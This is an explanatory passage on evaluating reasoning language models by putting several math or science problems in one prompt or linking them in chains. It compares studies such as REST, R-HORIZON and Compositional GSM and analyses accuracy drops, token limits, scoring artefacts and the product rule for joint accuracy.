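With the 30 problems of AIME24 (the 2024 contest) and s = 3, the prompts contain problems 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5, and so on up to 30-1-2. There are still 30 prompts, but 90 answers to mark. Every problem appears once in each position, so a lower score in the last position can't be due to harder problems landing there.

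In this design, each problem always has the same neighbours, so a problem that sets off very long working affects the same few others every time. A tester could average this out by shuffling the benchmark and repeating the whole procedure.

Pan and colleagues tested 34 models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. Five were mathematical: GSM8K, MATH500, AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23, which comes from an American competition easier than the AIME. The other two were GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, which has programming tasks. Prompts held up to 12 questions for GSM8K, up to 9 for MATH500 and AMC23, and up to 5 for the rest. The main score averages the results for all prompt sizes above one question, so for AIME24 it mixes prompts of two questions with prompts of five.

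### Small losses on easy problems, large ones on hard problems

DeepSeek-R1 is the full-size reasoning model whose output DeepSeek used to train the smaller R1 models. It barely noticed concatenation on GSM8K, but lost more than a third of its score on AIME24:

| Model and benchmark | One per prompt | Average when concatenated | Most questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 96.20% | 96.16% | 95.75% (12) |
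| DeepSeek-R1, MATH500 | 97.00% | 92.09% | 88.80% (9) |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME24 | 81.66% | 52.49% | 31.33% (5) |
| R1-32B, MATH500 | 94.60% | 88.97% | 85.00% (9) |
| R1-7B, MATH500 | 93.00% | 66.75% | 49.42% (9) |

R1-7B and R1-32B are 1.6 points apart on the original MATH500 and 22 points apart when its problems are concatenated. Pan and colleagues see this as the method's main advantage, because it makes an old benchmark useful again for distinguishing strong models. It is unclear whether the wider gap reflects a difference in mathematical ability.

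Accuracy sometimes fell on easy problems too. S1.1-32B, another reasoning model, solved 89.84% of GSM8K problems one at a time but only 70.71% three at a time. Under the same conditions, the accuracy of R1-7B, which has less than a quarter of the parameters, fell by half a percentage point. Both models can do grade-school arithmetic, so the difference must come from how they handle several questions at once.

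Small differences between some of the commercial models are best ignored, because o3-mini's reported average on AIME24 is 34.07%, while its scores at the four levels average 37.8%. For the models in the table, the reported and calculated averages agree to about a tenth of a point.

Models also lose accuracy on concatenated problems they can hardly have memorised. DeepSeek published R1-32B in January 2025, a few weeks before the AIME25 contest, yet its accuracy on AIME25 fell from 51.67% to 33.83%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH500 questions word for word, but the accuracy of its instruction-tuned version on MATH500 still fell from 83.60% to 56.59%. Pan and colleagues give contamination of ordinary benchmarks as one reason for developing REST, but concatenation only puts the same problems in new prompts.

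### Where the answers went wrong

Pan and colleagues sorted the failures of four models on AIME24 into six types:

| Type of failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Question omission | The model never works on one of the questions |
| Output truncation | The response reaches the token limit |
| Endless repetition | The model writes the same phrase over and over |
| Summary error | The final summary misstates or omits an answer from the working |
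| Format violation | The answer is not in the required box |
| Reasoning error | The working itself contains a mistake |

DeepSeek-R1's failures were mostly skipped questions and reasoning errors, which together accounted for 42.00%. For Light-R1-7B, a version of R1-7B with further training, repetition and truncation accounted for 48.90%. Pan and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the performance loss, but they are probably shares of all the questions. If they were shares of the loss, DeepSeek-R1's two most common types of failure would explain less than half of it, even though the other types were rare. None of the four models broke the format rule.

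In the printed examples, all from R1-7B, some of the failures have little to do with mathematics. In one, the model answered the first of two problems and never started the second. In another, it correctly counted 294 paths across a grid, but in its closing summary it discussed rearranging the letters of the word "ROOT", which appears in neither problem, and gave the answer as 12.

Some failures labeled "reasoning error" also involve confusion between tasks. One prompt ended with a question about the largest real part of an expression in one complex number. After a long attempt at the first problem, R1-7B restated the final question with a different formula and two complex numbers, then tried to solve its own version. Other reasoning errors would have happened without concatenation, since DeepSeek-R1 misses about 18% of AIME24 problems when given one at a time. To measure how many errors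 concatenation adds, a tester would have to classify failures on single problems in the same way.

Part of the explanation is that some models divide their tokens unevenly between questions. Pan and colleagues split AIME24 responses by question by hand and counted the tokens in each part. The models that handled concatenated problems well, such as DeepSeek-R1, wrote shorter working for the first question when others followed it. R1-7B often used a large part of its tokens on the first question and had too few left for the rest.

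Accuracy was accordingly highest for the first questions, and it fell more steeply towards the end as prompts got longer. When Pan and colleagues ordered the problems by how often R1-7B failed them, models did better with the easy ones first than with the hard ones first. They suggest that a hard opening problem leads to long, redundant working, which then disrupts what follows. A tester who keeps a benchmark's own order should therefore check whether it runs from easy to hard, because that would make the drop look smaller than it would in a random order.

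Marking also contributed to the losses. The standard scoring program uses fixed rules to find boxed answers. When Pan and colleagues had another language model pick out the answers, R1-7B's concatenated score on MATH500 rose from 66.75% to 70.59%, and R1-32B's rose from 88.97% to 92.18%. R1-32B had lost only 5.6 points, so its 3.2-point gain suggests that more than half of the apparent loss could be a marking problem. However, they did not re-mark the single-question responses, which would have made the comparison fairer. They kept the rule-based program because it is cheaper and more stable.

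### What a higher token limit changes

An obvious explanation for the drop is that the models reached their token limit. Reasoning models in REST could write up to about 32,000 tokens per response, which allowed an average of about 3,600 tokens per problem for nine MATH500 problems and 6,500 for five AIME problems. Some reasoning models reach a limit of this size on AIME even with one problem per prompt.

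Pan and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the limit to 128K for R1-7B and R1-32B. Almost nothing changed:

| Model and benchmark | 32K limit | 128K limit |
|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, MATH500 | 66.75% | 65.83% |
| R1-7B, AIME24 | 16.53% | 16.17% |
| R1-32B, MATH500 | 88.97% | 89.71% |
| R1-32B, AIME24 | 52.51% | 52.75% |

This check rules out the idea that these two models were close to finishing and only needed a higher token limit. Many of the truncated responses would probably never have reached an answer, since a model that is repeating itself will fill any limit. Length could still cause problems in other ways. A model may lose track of a question after 20,000 tokens of other working, or tend to stop early however many tokens it has left. The check also doesn't cover the other 32 models.

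It also doesn't show what happens under stricter limits. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with pairs of MATH500 problems, both answers had to fit into 10,240 tokens. R1-7B got both right at least once in 128 attempts for 32.4% of the pairs. Yet in REST the same model, given three MATH500 problems at a time, answered 83.67% of the questions correctly on its first attempt. That is an average of 0.49 errors per prompt, so at least 51% of the prompts had no errors.

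Two problems shouldn't be harder than three, so the set-up must explain most of the contrast. The lower token limit is a likely cause. Liu and colleagues also left out the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message that these models saw in training, and used a different program to extract answers. We can't tell from their results how much each of these three differences mattered. A tester can avoid the uncertainty by giving every problem in a concatenated prompt as many tokens as it would get alone, and by reporting how many responses still reach the limit.

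### Models trained to be brief

Some developers train reasoning models to keep their working short by rewarding brevity as well as correct answers. These models held up much better in REST. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max and R1-1.5B have exactly the same score on single MATH500 problems, but not on nine at a time:

| Model | One per prompt | Nine per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 83.40% | 22.40% |
| L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, trained for brevity | 83.40% | 67.11% |
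| R1-7B | 93.00% | 49.42% |
| Efficient-R1-7B, trained for brevity | 88.20% | 66.02% |
| AReaL-boba-RL-7B, further trained for accuracy | 95.00% | 38.07% |

A model that writes less on each problem is less likely to hit the token limit and generates less text before reaching the next question. Efficient-R1-7B scores lower than R1-7B on single problems but much higher when nine are concatenated. Further training raised AReaL-boba-RL-7B's single-problem score by two points but left it 11 points behind R1-7B on nine problems.

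This makes it hard to call the drop a failure of reasoning. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max and R1-1.5B solve the same share of problems one at a time, but L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max scores about three times as high in the right-hand column. Most of that 45-point difference presumably comes from how much they write rather than from mathematical ability.

Pan and colleagues take roughly the view that knowing when to stop is part of reasoning well, and they treat the ability to shorten early answers as a skill that models need. That is reasonable for testing how a model will cope with a long list of requests. It doesn't help determine whether a model has a general method for solving each problem, because a verbose model may have an excellent one.

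### Earlier work found little harm

Researchers first put several questions into one prompt to save money. Batch prompting, introduced in 2023, spreads the cost of the instructions over many questions. Pan and colleagues say that the early studies used simple tasks, such as text classification and commonsense questions, and led to the view that language models are natural multi-problem solvers. One of those studies also found that a question's position hardly mattered. REST's results on GSM8K are consistent with these findings, but its results on AIME24 show that they don't extend to every task.

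In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) found that batching could even help reasoning models. They gave OpenAI's o1 up to 15 questions at a time from the same benchmark. With 15 questions, its accuracy fell from 97% to 96% on GSM8K but rose from 88% to 91% on MATH500, where it used about 2,200 reasoning tokens per question, down from about 9,800. Phrases such as "let me double-check" became much rarer in batches.

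The rise on MATH500 is only three questions out of 100, so it may be chance. The single-question score may also have been too low, because Srivastava and colleagues marked a response as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before answering, which sometimes happened when a model kept rechecking a single problem. The study didn't include AIME, where REST found some of its largest losses. But it did include BBEH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, where o1 scored 42% with one question per prompt and 43% with 15, so concatenation doesn't always reduce accuracy, even on hard problems.

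Srivastava and colleagues also report that when the questions in a batch are similar, a model can carry over a pattern from the early ones to the later ones. This would be a serious flaw in a test that combined concatenation with a new number base. Nine base-7 sums in one prompt would act partly as worked examples for each other, and worked examples greatly improved GPT-4's addition in base 9. Mixing different kinds of problems reduces the risk.

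### Reading other problems and answering them

In REST, a model has to read several problems and answer them all. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) separates the effect of reading extra problems from the effect of answering them. "Extraneous load" is a term from psychology for the mental effort caused by how a task is presented rather than by the task itself. The prompts contain up to 50 short word problems, then repeat one question at the end and tell the model to answer only that one. Any loss of accuracy then comes from reading the other problems or failing to ignore them.

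Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters averaged 89.3% accuracy with the target problem alone, 87.8% with ten problems present and 75.3% with fifty. The drop at fifty problems varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B lost only 1.5 points, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.5% to 44.0%.

REST never puts more than 12 problems in a prompt, so difficulty reading long prompts probably explains little of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points for Gupta and colleagues' models with ten problems in a prompt, and by 44 points for R1-7B on MATH500 with nine. The comparison is rough because the models differ and MATH500 problems are much harder than Gupta and colleagues' word problems.

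The other problems lowered accuracy more when they resembled the target. If the target was about Julia's scones, a similar problem might be about Julia's cookies but involve different operations. With ten problems, accuracy was 87.8% when the others were unlike the target and 79.7% when they were similar. Mixing up the sentences of all ten problems lowered accuracy much more, from 89.5% to 55.1%. Using problems with different names and settings, and keeping each in its own block, should therefore keep interference low.

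Gupta and colleagues also measured how a second task affected accuracy on the main problem. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.1% when the model also had to work out 34 × 26 and report the product with its main answer. It fell to 82.2% when the model had to count how often the word "the" appeared, but remembering three words made no difference.

They came closer to REST's situation with questions about documents, which they also gave to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models from 2025. The model saw the relevant text alone, or with four others, or with four others and extra questions about them. Only the answer to the original question counted. The scores measure how far the words of the answer overlap with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

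| Model and texts | One text, one question | Five texts, one question | Five texts, several questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contracts | 68.5 | 59.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, contracts | 78.0 | 71.3 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5, scientific papers | 50.6 | 42.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, scientific papers | 42.3 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Reading the extra texts and answering the extra questions both lowered the scores. On scientific papers, answering lowered GPT-5's score by 13 points and reading lowered it by 8, while for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading lowered the score more than answering did. Whole papers are far longer than mathematics problems, so reading should matter less in a test like REST.

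The same three conditions would work well for mathematics. A tester could present each problem alone, then among others with only that problem to answer, and then among others with all of them to answer. The drop in score from the first condition to the second would measure the effect of having to read the other problems, and the drop from the second to the third would measure the effect of having to answer them.

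As a model answers, though, it adds to the text it has to read, and by the fifth problem it may have produced thousands of tokens of working. Pan and colleagues suspect that this working disrupts later answers. Liu and colleagues' experiments offer weak evidence against that. In one, four R1 models attempted a second, unrelated problem after receiving either the answer to the first or the answer together with the working. They solved 57.2% of problems with the answer alone and 58.3% with the working included. The second problem had its own token limit, so including the working didn't reduce the tokens available for solving it. The instructions also differed between the two prompts, which makes the comparison less certain.

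### Dividing effort in 2026

Several studies from 2026 directly test how a model divides its effort by giving it one token budget for a whole set of problems. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave six flagship models sets of six problems under a shared budget. It focused on failures on problems that the same model had already solved alone, since these point to poor allocation rather than a lack of ability. Under moderate pressure and without tools, three of the six models would have done better by splitting the budget equally.

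*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) presents the task as an exam with a visible point value for each question. The model writes all its working in one stretch, up to the token limit, then gives its answers in a separate turn that doesn't count towards the limit. This way, it can't lose credit for an answer it found but had no room to write down. The study still concludes that reasoning models fail to ration their effort across questions.

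Training may remove this habit. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to divide a shared budget among three problems. Its "Hard" papers place the more difficult problems early, so a model has to stop working on one at the right time and move on. REST also found this order harder, though its models had no instructions about a budget.

The broadest test of recent models used much easier tasks. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model between 2 and 2,000 small items, such as film reviews to classify or sums to work out, and asked for one total. They used only items that every model got right when given one at a time. Accuracy declined slowly at first as the number of items grew, then collapsed, and no model got more than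 40% of the totals right with 1,000 items or more.

The number of items mattered more than the amount of text. When Chen and colleagues padded each item with irrelevant sentences, more than doubling its length, success rates hardly changed. Shuffling the items also made little difference, whereas order did affect results in REST. Perhaps order matters mainly when an early problem can use up a large share of the effort, which a film review can't do.

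Scoring only a single total is severe, however. A model that got 99.9% of items right would get all 1,000 right only about 37% of the time, so totals could often be wrong even when accuracy on single items was excellent. But some models did get many items wrong. When Chen and colleagues also asked for an answer to each item, Grok 4 Fast's failed runs contained 117 wrong items on average. Models skipped items in only 171 of 4,620 runs, almost all of which had 500 items or more. In REST, DeepSeek-R1 often skipped questions even though prompts contained no more than five, so skipping seems to depend more on the length of the working than on the number of questions.

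These results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on REST itself. Their predecessors still divided effort badly in August, but under budgets tight enough to make them choose among problems. The drop could be much smaller if models had ample room for every problem, and finding out would require a new test that includes that condition.

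## Scoring whole chains and linked problems

REST marks each question separately, so a response with four right answers out of five scores 80%. Joint accuracy counts only the prompts in which the model answers every question correctly. It falls as prompts include more questions, even if the model is just as accurate on each one, because more answers have to be right at once. To interpret a low joint score, a tester needs to know how much of a drop to expect from the added questions alone.

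### The product rule

If a model's errors on different questions are independent, its expected joint accuracy is the product of its accuracies on the single questions. This is the product rule. Suppose a model answers question A correctly in a fraction a of its responses and question B in a fraction b. If getting A right doesn't change its chance of getting B right, it gets B right in a fraction b of the responses where A was right, so it gets both right in a × b of all responses. The same reasoning applies to each further question.

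R1-7B scores 93% on single MATH500 problems. The rule predicts 0.93² = 86% for pairs and 0.93⁵ = 70% for chains of five.

Multiplying averages like this works even when some problems are harder than others, provided the tester combines them at random. If a model always solved 93% of the problems and never solved the rest, about 86% of random pairs would contain two problems it could solve. But if the tester paired neighbours in a benchmark ordered from easy to hard, nearly all the unsolvable problems would be paired with each other, and joint accuracy would be close to 93%. It is safer to multiply the accuracies of the problems in each prompt and then average over the prompts.

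A small error in the measured accuracy on single problems causes a large error in the predicted accuracy on long chains. For a chain of 16 problems, a single-problem accuracy of 91% gives a predicted chain accuracy of 22%, while 95% gives 44%. If the scoring program rejects a few correct answers to single problems, the prediction for the chain may be far too low.

When a model gets several attempts, joint Pass@k should be compared with 1 − (1 − ab)ᵏ, where a and b are its single-attempt success rates on the two problems, not with the product of the two Pass@k scores. Liu and colleagues give the example of two problems that a model solves half the time each. With two attempts at each problem separately, it has a 75% chance of solving each and a 56% chance of solving both. With two attempts at the pair, it has only a 44% chance of solving both, because a single response must answer both correctly.

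### Shared causes and interference

Errors in one response often have a common cause. Suppose 5% of responses fail completely, perhaps because the model gets stuck repeating a phrase, and the rest have about 97.9% accuracy on each question. Overall accuracy on each question is still 93%, but joint accuracy is 91% for pairs and 85% for chains of five, well above the 86% and 70% that the rule predicts, because the errors are concentrated in a few responses.

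*APIFlow-Bench*, an August 2026 benchmark of agent tasks, reported 94.9% accuracy per step. If steps failed independently, about 35% of 20-step runs would succeed, but 72.7% did. If both reported figures describe the same runs, each run had about one failed step on average, but only 27.3% of runs failed, so the failed runs would have contained nearly four failed steps each. Lenient grading may explain part of the difference, since passing runs that contain a faulty step also raises the observed success rate.

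Interference between problems lowers joint accuracy. If a model solves 93% of problems alone but only 80% of them when two share a prompt, it would solve both problems in a prompt 64% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

Limits on joint accuracy help to distinguish interference between questions from bunching of errors. If a model still gets each of two questions right in 93% of the paired responses, it misses each one in 7%. At most 14% of responses can then contain a miss, so joint accuracy must be at least 86%, however the errors overlap. It can't exceed 93%, because both answers must be right. For five questions the range is 65% to 93%. A joint accuracy of 50% on pairs would therefore prove that accuracy on at least one of the paired questions had dropped below 93%.

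Testers should calculate the product of the accuracies twice. They should first use accuracies from single-problem prompts, which shows the total effect of combining the problems. They should then use per-question accuracies from the combined prompts, which shows only whether errors tend to occur together.

### A measure of deviation for pairs

In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat the product rule as one an ideal reasoning model should obey. To test it, they built LoRe-Compo by joining the 500 problems of MATH500 into 250 pairs. The problems in each pair come from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry, so they are less likely to require the same knowledge.

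Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if the rule holds, the logarithm of accuracy on the pair equals the sum of the logarithms of accuracy on the two problems. Zhang and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two sides over all pairs, then divide by the total of the predicted values, ignoring their signs. A score of 0 means the rule holds exactly for every pair. With eight responses to each prompt and a limit of 20,480 tokens, ten reasoning models scored between 0.69 and 2.37. R1-7B scored 1.17. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models don't follow the rule.

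These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The measure ignores direction, so a model that missed some single problems but got every pair right would score 1, even though it did better than the rule predicts. Eight responses also give a noisy estimate of accuracy. If a model had a 93% chance on every single problem and exactly the predicted 86.5% on every pair, random variation alone would produce a score of about 1.0. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, which changes the amount of noise, but 1.17 is not clearly different from the score of a model that follows the rule. Testers must also decide how to handle pairs that a model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and any small number substituted for zero can dominate the total.

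Some of the losses are real, though. One pair asks for the number of six-cookie assortments that can be made from three kinds, and then for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. R1-1.5B solved each problem every time on its own, but it solved both in only 25% of its responses to the pair. It wrote about 2,200 and 3,500 tokens for the separate problems but only about 700 for the pair. In the response that Zhang and colleagues print, it uses the right method for the polynomial but adds eleven numbers incorrectly, getting −1 instead of −10.

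They then trained the model on correct solutions in which the working for a pair was about as long as the combined working for its two problems solved separately. Afterwards, the model wrote about 4,300 tokens for the same pair and got both answers right 87.5% of the time. A model can therefore lose accuracy on pairs by writing too little, as well as by reaching its length limit.

### Pairs that almost no model solved

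In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported much more dramatic results on the same 250 pairs. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs for which at least one response contained both answers:

| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 4.0 | 17.2 | 28.4 | – |
| R1-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 26.0 | 32.4 |
| R1-8B | 13.2 | 30.4 | 34.0 | 37.2 |
| R1-14B | 2.0 | 14.4 | 21.2 | 25.2 |
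| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 27.2 | – | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.8 | 14.8 | 27.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.6 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 38.4 |

The scores in each row do not form a smooth curve from a single experiment. Liu and colleagues took the one-attempt figures for the four R1 models from Zhang and colleagues, who may have used a different protocol. For the other models, they used different sampling settings for one attempt than for several. GPT-OSS-20B scores lower with 32 attempts than with 8, which would be impossible if the 32 included the 8.

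R1-7B's joint accuracy of 2.4% is hard to reconcile with its other results. The product rule predicts 86% from its usual score on single MATH500 problems. Zhang and colleagues measured 86.8% on single problems with the same 10,240-token limit as Liu and colleagues, which still predicts 75% for pairs. By the limit explained above, 2.4% also means that the model got at most about 51% of the individual answers right, yet in REST it got 84% right with three problems in each prompt.

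The protocol is a more likely cause than an inability to handle two problems, as the comparison with REST suggested. This is still an inference, but Liu and colleagues' other results support it.

They also gave the R1 models the second problem of each pair without the first, with a full 10,240 tokens to solve it. The four models solved an average of 36.2% of these problems, even though a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, with the same token limit, three of the four had scored between 71.6% and 86.8% on single MATH500 problems, so most of the loss occurs even without pairing. The average rose to 57.2% when they also supplied the answer to the first problem and told the models to think step by step. The first answer doesn't help solve the second problem, so the added instructions probably caused the improvement.

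The missing chat template may explain that sensitivity to wording. Without it, a reasoning model may answer too briefly or fail to stop after answering. Token counts suggest that some models did fail to stop. If the recorded totals cover every response, R1-8B averaged about 9,900 tokens per response on single problems, just short of the limit. Two problems sharing that limit would leave even less room for each.

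Answer extraction may also have capped the scores. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of attempts at the second problem from two to eight, R1-7B's score stayed between 61.2% and 61.6%, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose only from 62.0% to 62.4%. No model scored above 62.4%. Such different models are unlikely to have the same mathematical limit, but their scores could level off at the same point if the scoring program failed to recognise many correct answers. MATH500 contains many expressions that can be written in several ways, and the program compares them only as text.

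If the program could credit only 62.4% of answers, it could credit both answers in about 0.624² = 38.9% of random pairs. The best joint score, after 128 attempts, was 38.4%. This close match doesn't prove that extraction limited the score, but a tester could check by reading a few dozen responses that the program marked wrong.

A ceiling of 39% can't by itself explain a first-attempt score of 2.4%. The shared token limit and the prompt format would have to explain the rest, or the imported figures may come from another set-up. The results don't justify the claim that reasoning models can't solve two problems at once, let alone that they memorise.

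### Changing a number so that the old answer fails

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) presents Compositional GSM, a test made from 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems. In each pair, the answer to the first problem, X, replaces a number in the second. Unlike concatenation, this linking can make a memorized answer to the second problem wrong.

In the first problem of one pair, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The answer is the number of female Scottish unicorns, 6, which becomes X in the second problem. There, Peter's locker is X cubic inches, a quarter as big as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's. Timothy's locker is therefore 8X, or 48, cubic inches.

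Hosseini and colleagues chose the pairs so that X differed from the original number and changed the final answer. They had solutions to the GSM8K problems as short programs, so they could get the new answer by running the program with the new number. To catch problems that no longer made sense, they collected 16 solutions to each from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If fewer than four agreed with the program, they checked the problem by hand and rewrote it if necessary. About a quarter of the problems needed this manual check.

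The test used three sets of problems: the originals, the second problems with the new number written in, and the linked pairs. If accuracy drops when only the number changes, models were probably relying on stored answers. If joint accuracy is below the product of the two single accuracies, something about the linked format is causing errors.

Most models scored about the same on the modified problems as on the originals, so memorized answers can't account for much of their accuracy on GSM8K. The models could still have relied on familiar routines, because changing a number doesn't change the steps of the solution.

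Joint accuracy on the linked pairs was another matter. The table shows how far it fell below the product, in percentage points:

| Models compared | More expensive model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1.1 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 70B and 8B | 4.9 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 18.0 | 37.3 |

These models date from 2024 and no longer indicate what leading models can do, but their results show that models with similar scores on single problems can differ greatly on linked ones. GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on GSM8K, but its shortfall on linked problems was 13 times as large. Training in mathematics didn't reliably help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of the linked grade-school pairs.

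Hosseini and colleagues found that some models did worse on the first problem when a second one followed it, typically because they overlooked a word such as "each". Some models also got the second problem wrong after solving the first, although they could solve it alone. In a further test with four models, putting an unrelated problem first barely affected accuracy on the second. The models struggled only when the second problem depended on the first answer.

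The conditions still differ in one way, because the single problems contained an ordinary number while the linked ones contained the letter X. A tester could add a version that presents the second problem alone, preceded by "Let X = 6". If accuracy also dropped on this version, the letter would explain part of the drop on the linked problems.

Further training on GSM8K solutions gives clearer evidence of narrow learning. When Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on these solutions, its accuracy on both GSM8K and linked pairs improved for the first 100 steps. By 400 steps, its GSM8K score had risen further, but its score on linked pairs, which use the same arithmetic, had dropped.

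### Links that restore the original number

*R-HORIZON* (2025) uses longer chains of harder problems, for which there is often no program that can work out a new answer. It therefore links the problems in a way that keeps their original answers. Suppose the first problem's answer is a, and the second problem contains a number m. The test replaces m with a variable whose value is f(x) = x + (m − a), where x is the model's answer to the first problem and the prompt gives m − a as a plain number. If the model answers the first problem correctly, the variable equals m.

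For a correct first answer, x = a, and

f(a) = a + (m − a) = m.

The second problem therefore has its original number again, and its original answer.

Take the earlier questions about the perfect square B6 and the perfect nth power 2²⁴, where a = 2 and m = 24. The link is f(x) = x + 22. The second question becomes "Let Y be your answer to question 1 plus 22. For how many whole numbers n greater than 1 is 2 to the power Y a perfect nth power?" The correct answer is still 7. A model that has memorised the original can recognise the rest of the wording and write 7 without working out Y. (The link 12X has the same weakness, because 12 × 2 is also 24.)

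A chain like this can test whether a model keeps track of several problems, but it can't rule out that the model recalled the answers. Adding a number to the link fixes this. With f(x) = x + 23, for example, the exponent becomes 25 and the answer becomes 2, so a memorized answer of 7 is wrong. However, someone has to work out and check every new answer.

The original links do offer one way to detect recall. A tester could count how often a model gives a later problem's original answer after getting the link wrong. For example, if the model overlooks 16 and answers 1 to the first question, Y should be 23 and the second answer should be 1. If the model answers 7 instead, it did not use its own first answer. Some of these cases will be coincidences, or corrections that the model made without saying so, but a high count would suggest recall.

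### How far accuracy fell in long chains

*R-HORIZON* gives credit only if every answer in the chain is correct. It used another model to extract the answers and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per response, which avoids some of the problems with the October 2026 pairs. The 25 models in the test generally lost accuracy as the chains grew. The predictions in this table apply the product rule to average accuracy on single problems, so they are approximate:

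| Model and benchmark | Single problems | Chain length | Product rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, AMC23 | 90.2% | 2 | 81% | 48.8% |
| R1-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME25 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME24 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME25 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |

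The product rule accounts for much of the fall in some rows and little in others. Qwen3-235B-Thinking almost matched the prediction on AIME24 but fell 38 points short of it on AIME25. Memorisation may have kept the AIME24 score higher, because those problems had been public for a year longer and a model can still use memorised answers when problems are linked this way. But the two contests also contain different problems, and only 30 each, so other explanations are possible.

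*R-HORIZON* sorted the failures by type and found that few came from working out a linked value. Mistakes in solving a particular problem increased fastest as chains got longer, and models often stopped after answering only some of the questions. *REST* found similar results with unlinked problems, which suggests that most of the loss in accuracy comes from having several problems in one response.

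In longer chains, R1-7B's errors tended to occur after 4,000 to 6,000 tokens and R1-32B's after 8,000 to 10,000. *R-HORIZON* interprets these figures as limits on how far each model can reason effectively. In more than half the problems, the models never rechecked anything outside the current one, so an error in an early answer could pass unnoticed into every later problem.

For that reason, per-question accuracy is a poor score for linked problems. Suppose a model solves each problem 93% of the time when it has the right number from the previous one. In a chain of five, it will get the second answer right only 86% of the time and the fifth 70%, because any earlier mistake makes the later answers wrong. The average is 81%, although the model solves each problem as reliably as before. Joint accuracy avoids this distortion because a chain counts as wrong after the first mistake, and the mistakes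 that follow from it don't lower the score further.

Training affected chains and single problems very differently. The table shows R1-7B's accuracy on MATH500 before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers:

| Training problems | Single problems | Chains of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Linked pairs | 95.4% | 21.4% |
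| Linked chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% |

Training on chains of four raised accuracy on chains of eight more than fourfold, while accuracy on single problems rose by only one point. After training, the product rule predicts about 64% for chains of eight, so most of the shortfall had disappeared. The model could evidently solve the individual problems before this training. It may have learned to divide its effort better among them, since *R-HORIZON* also found that models trained on linked problems wrote shorter responses to chains and spread their tokens more sensibly across the problems.

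### Skills needed only in long chains

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, try to separate these effects in a formula. They write p for the chance of solving one step correctly and sⱼ for the chance that everything is still correct after step j:

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁, with s₀ = 1.

The extra factor σⱼ stands for skills needed only in longer chains, such as keeping track of earlier results. If every σⱼ is 1, the formula is the product rule. If some are lower, a model can be very reliable on single steps and still fail on chains.

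The chains consist of linked GSM8K problems. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and a girl saving for the wallet needs another $5. The last problem is about writing letters, and it uses the 5 from the previous answer as the number of pages in each letter. This changes the correct answer from 624 to 1,040, so a memorized answer would be wrong.

Before training, Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model, solved 82.79% of single problems. The product rule predicts 68.54% for chains of two and 56.75% for chains of three, but the model solved 35.06% and 20.07% of them. Motwani and colleagues conclude that accuracy on single steps isn't enough.

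Calculating σ from their results gives about 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for chains of length two to five. The values do not decline steadily, and the first link alone eliminates about half of the expected successes. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from using an earlier answer at all, rather than from a skill that fails only in long chains.

To improve σ, Motwani and colleagues trained the model on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy changed as follows:

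| Chain length | Before training | After training on chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.79% | 85.97% |
| 2 | 35.06% | 58.51% |
| 3 | 20.07% | 36.39% |
| 4 | 6.70% | 18.77% |
| 5 | 3.57% | 9.82% |

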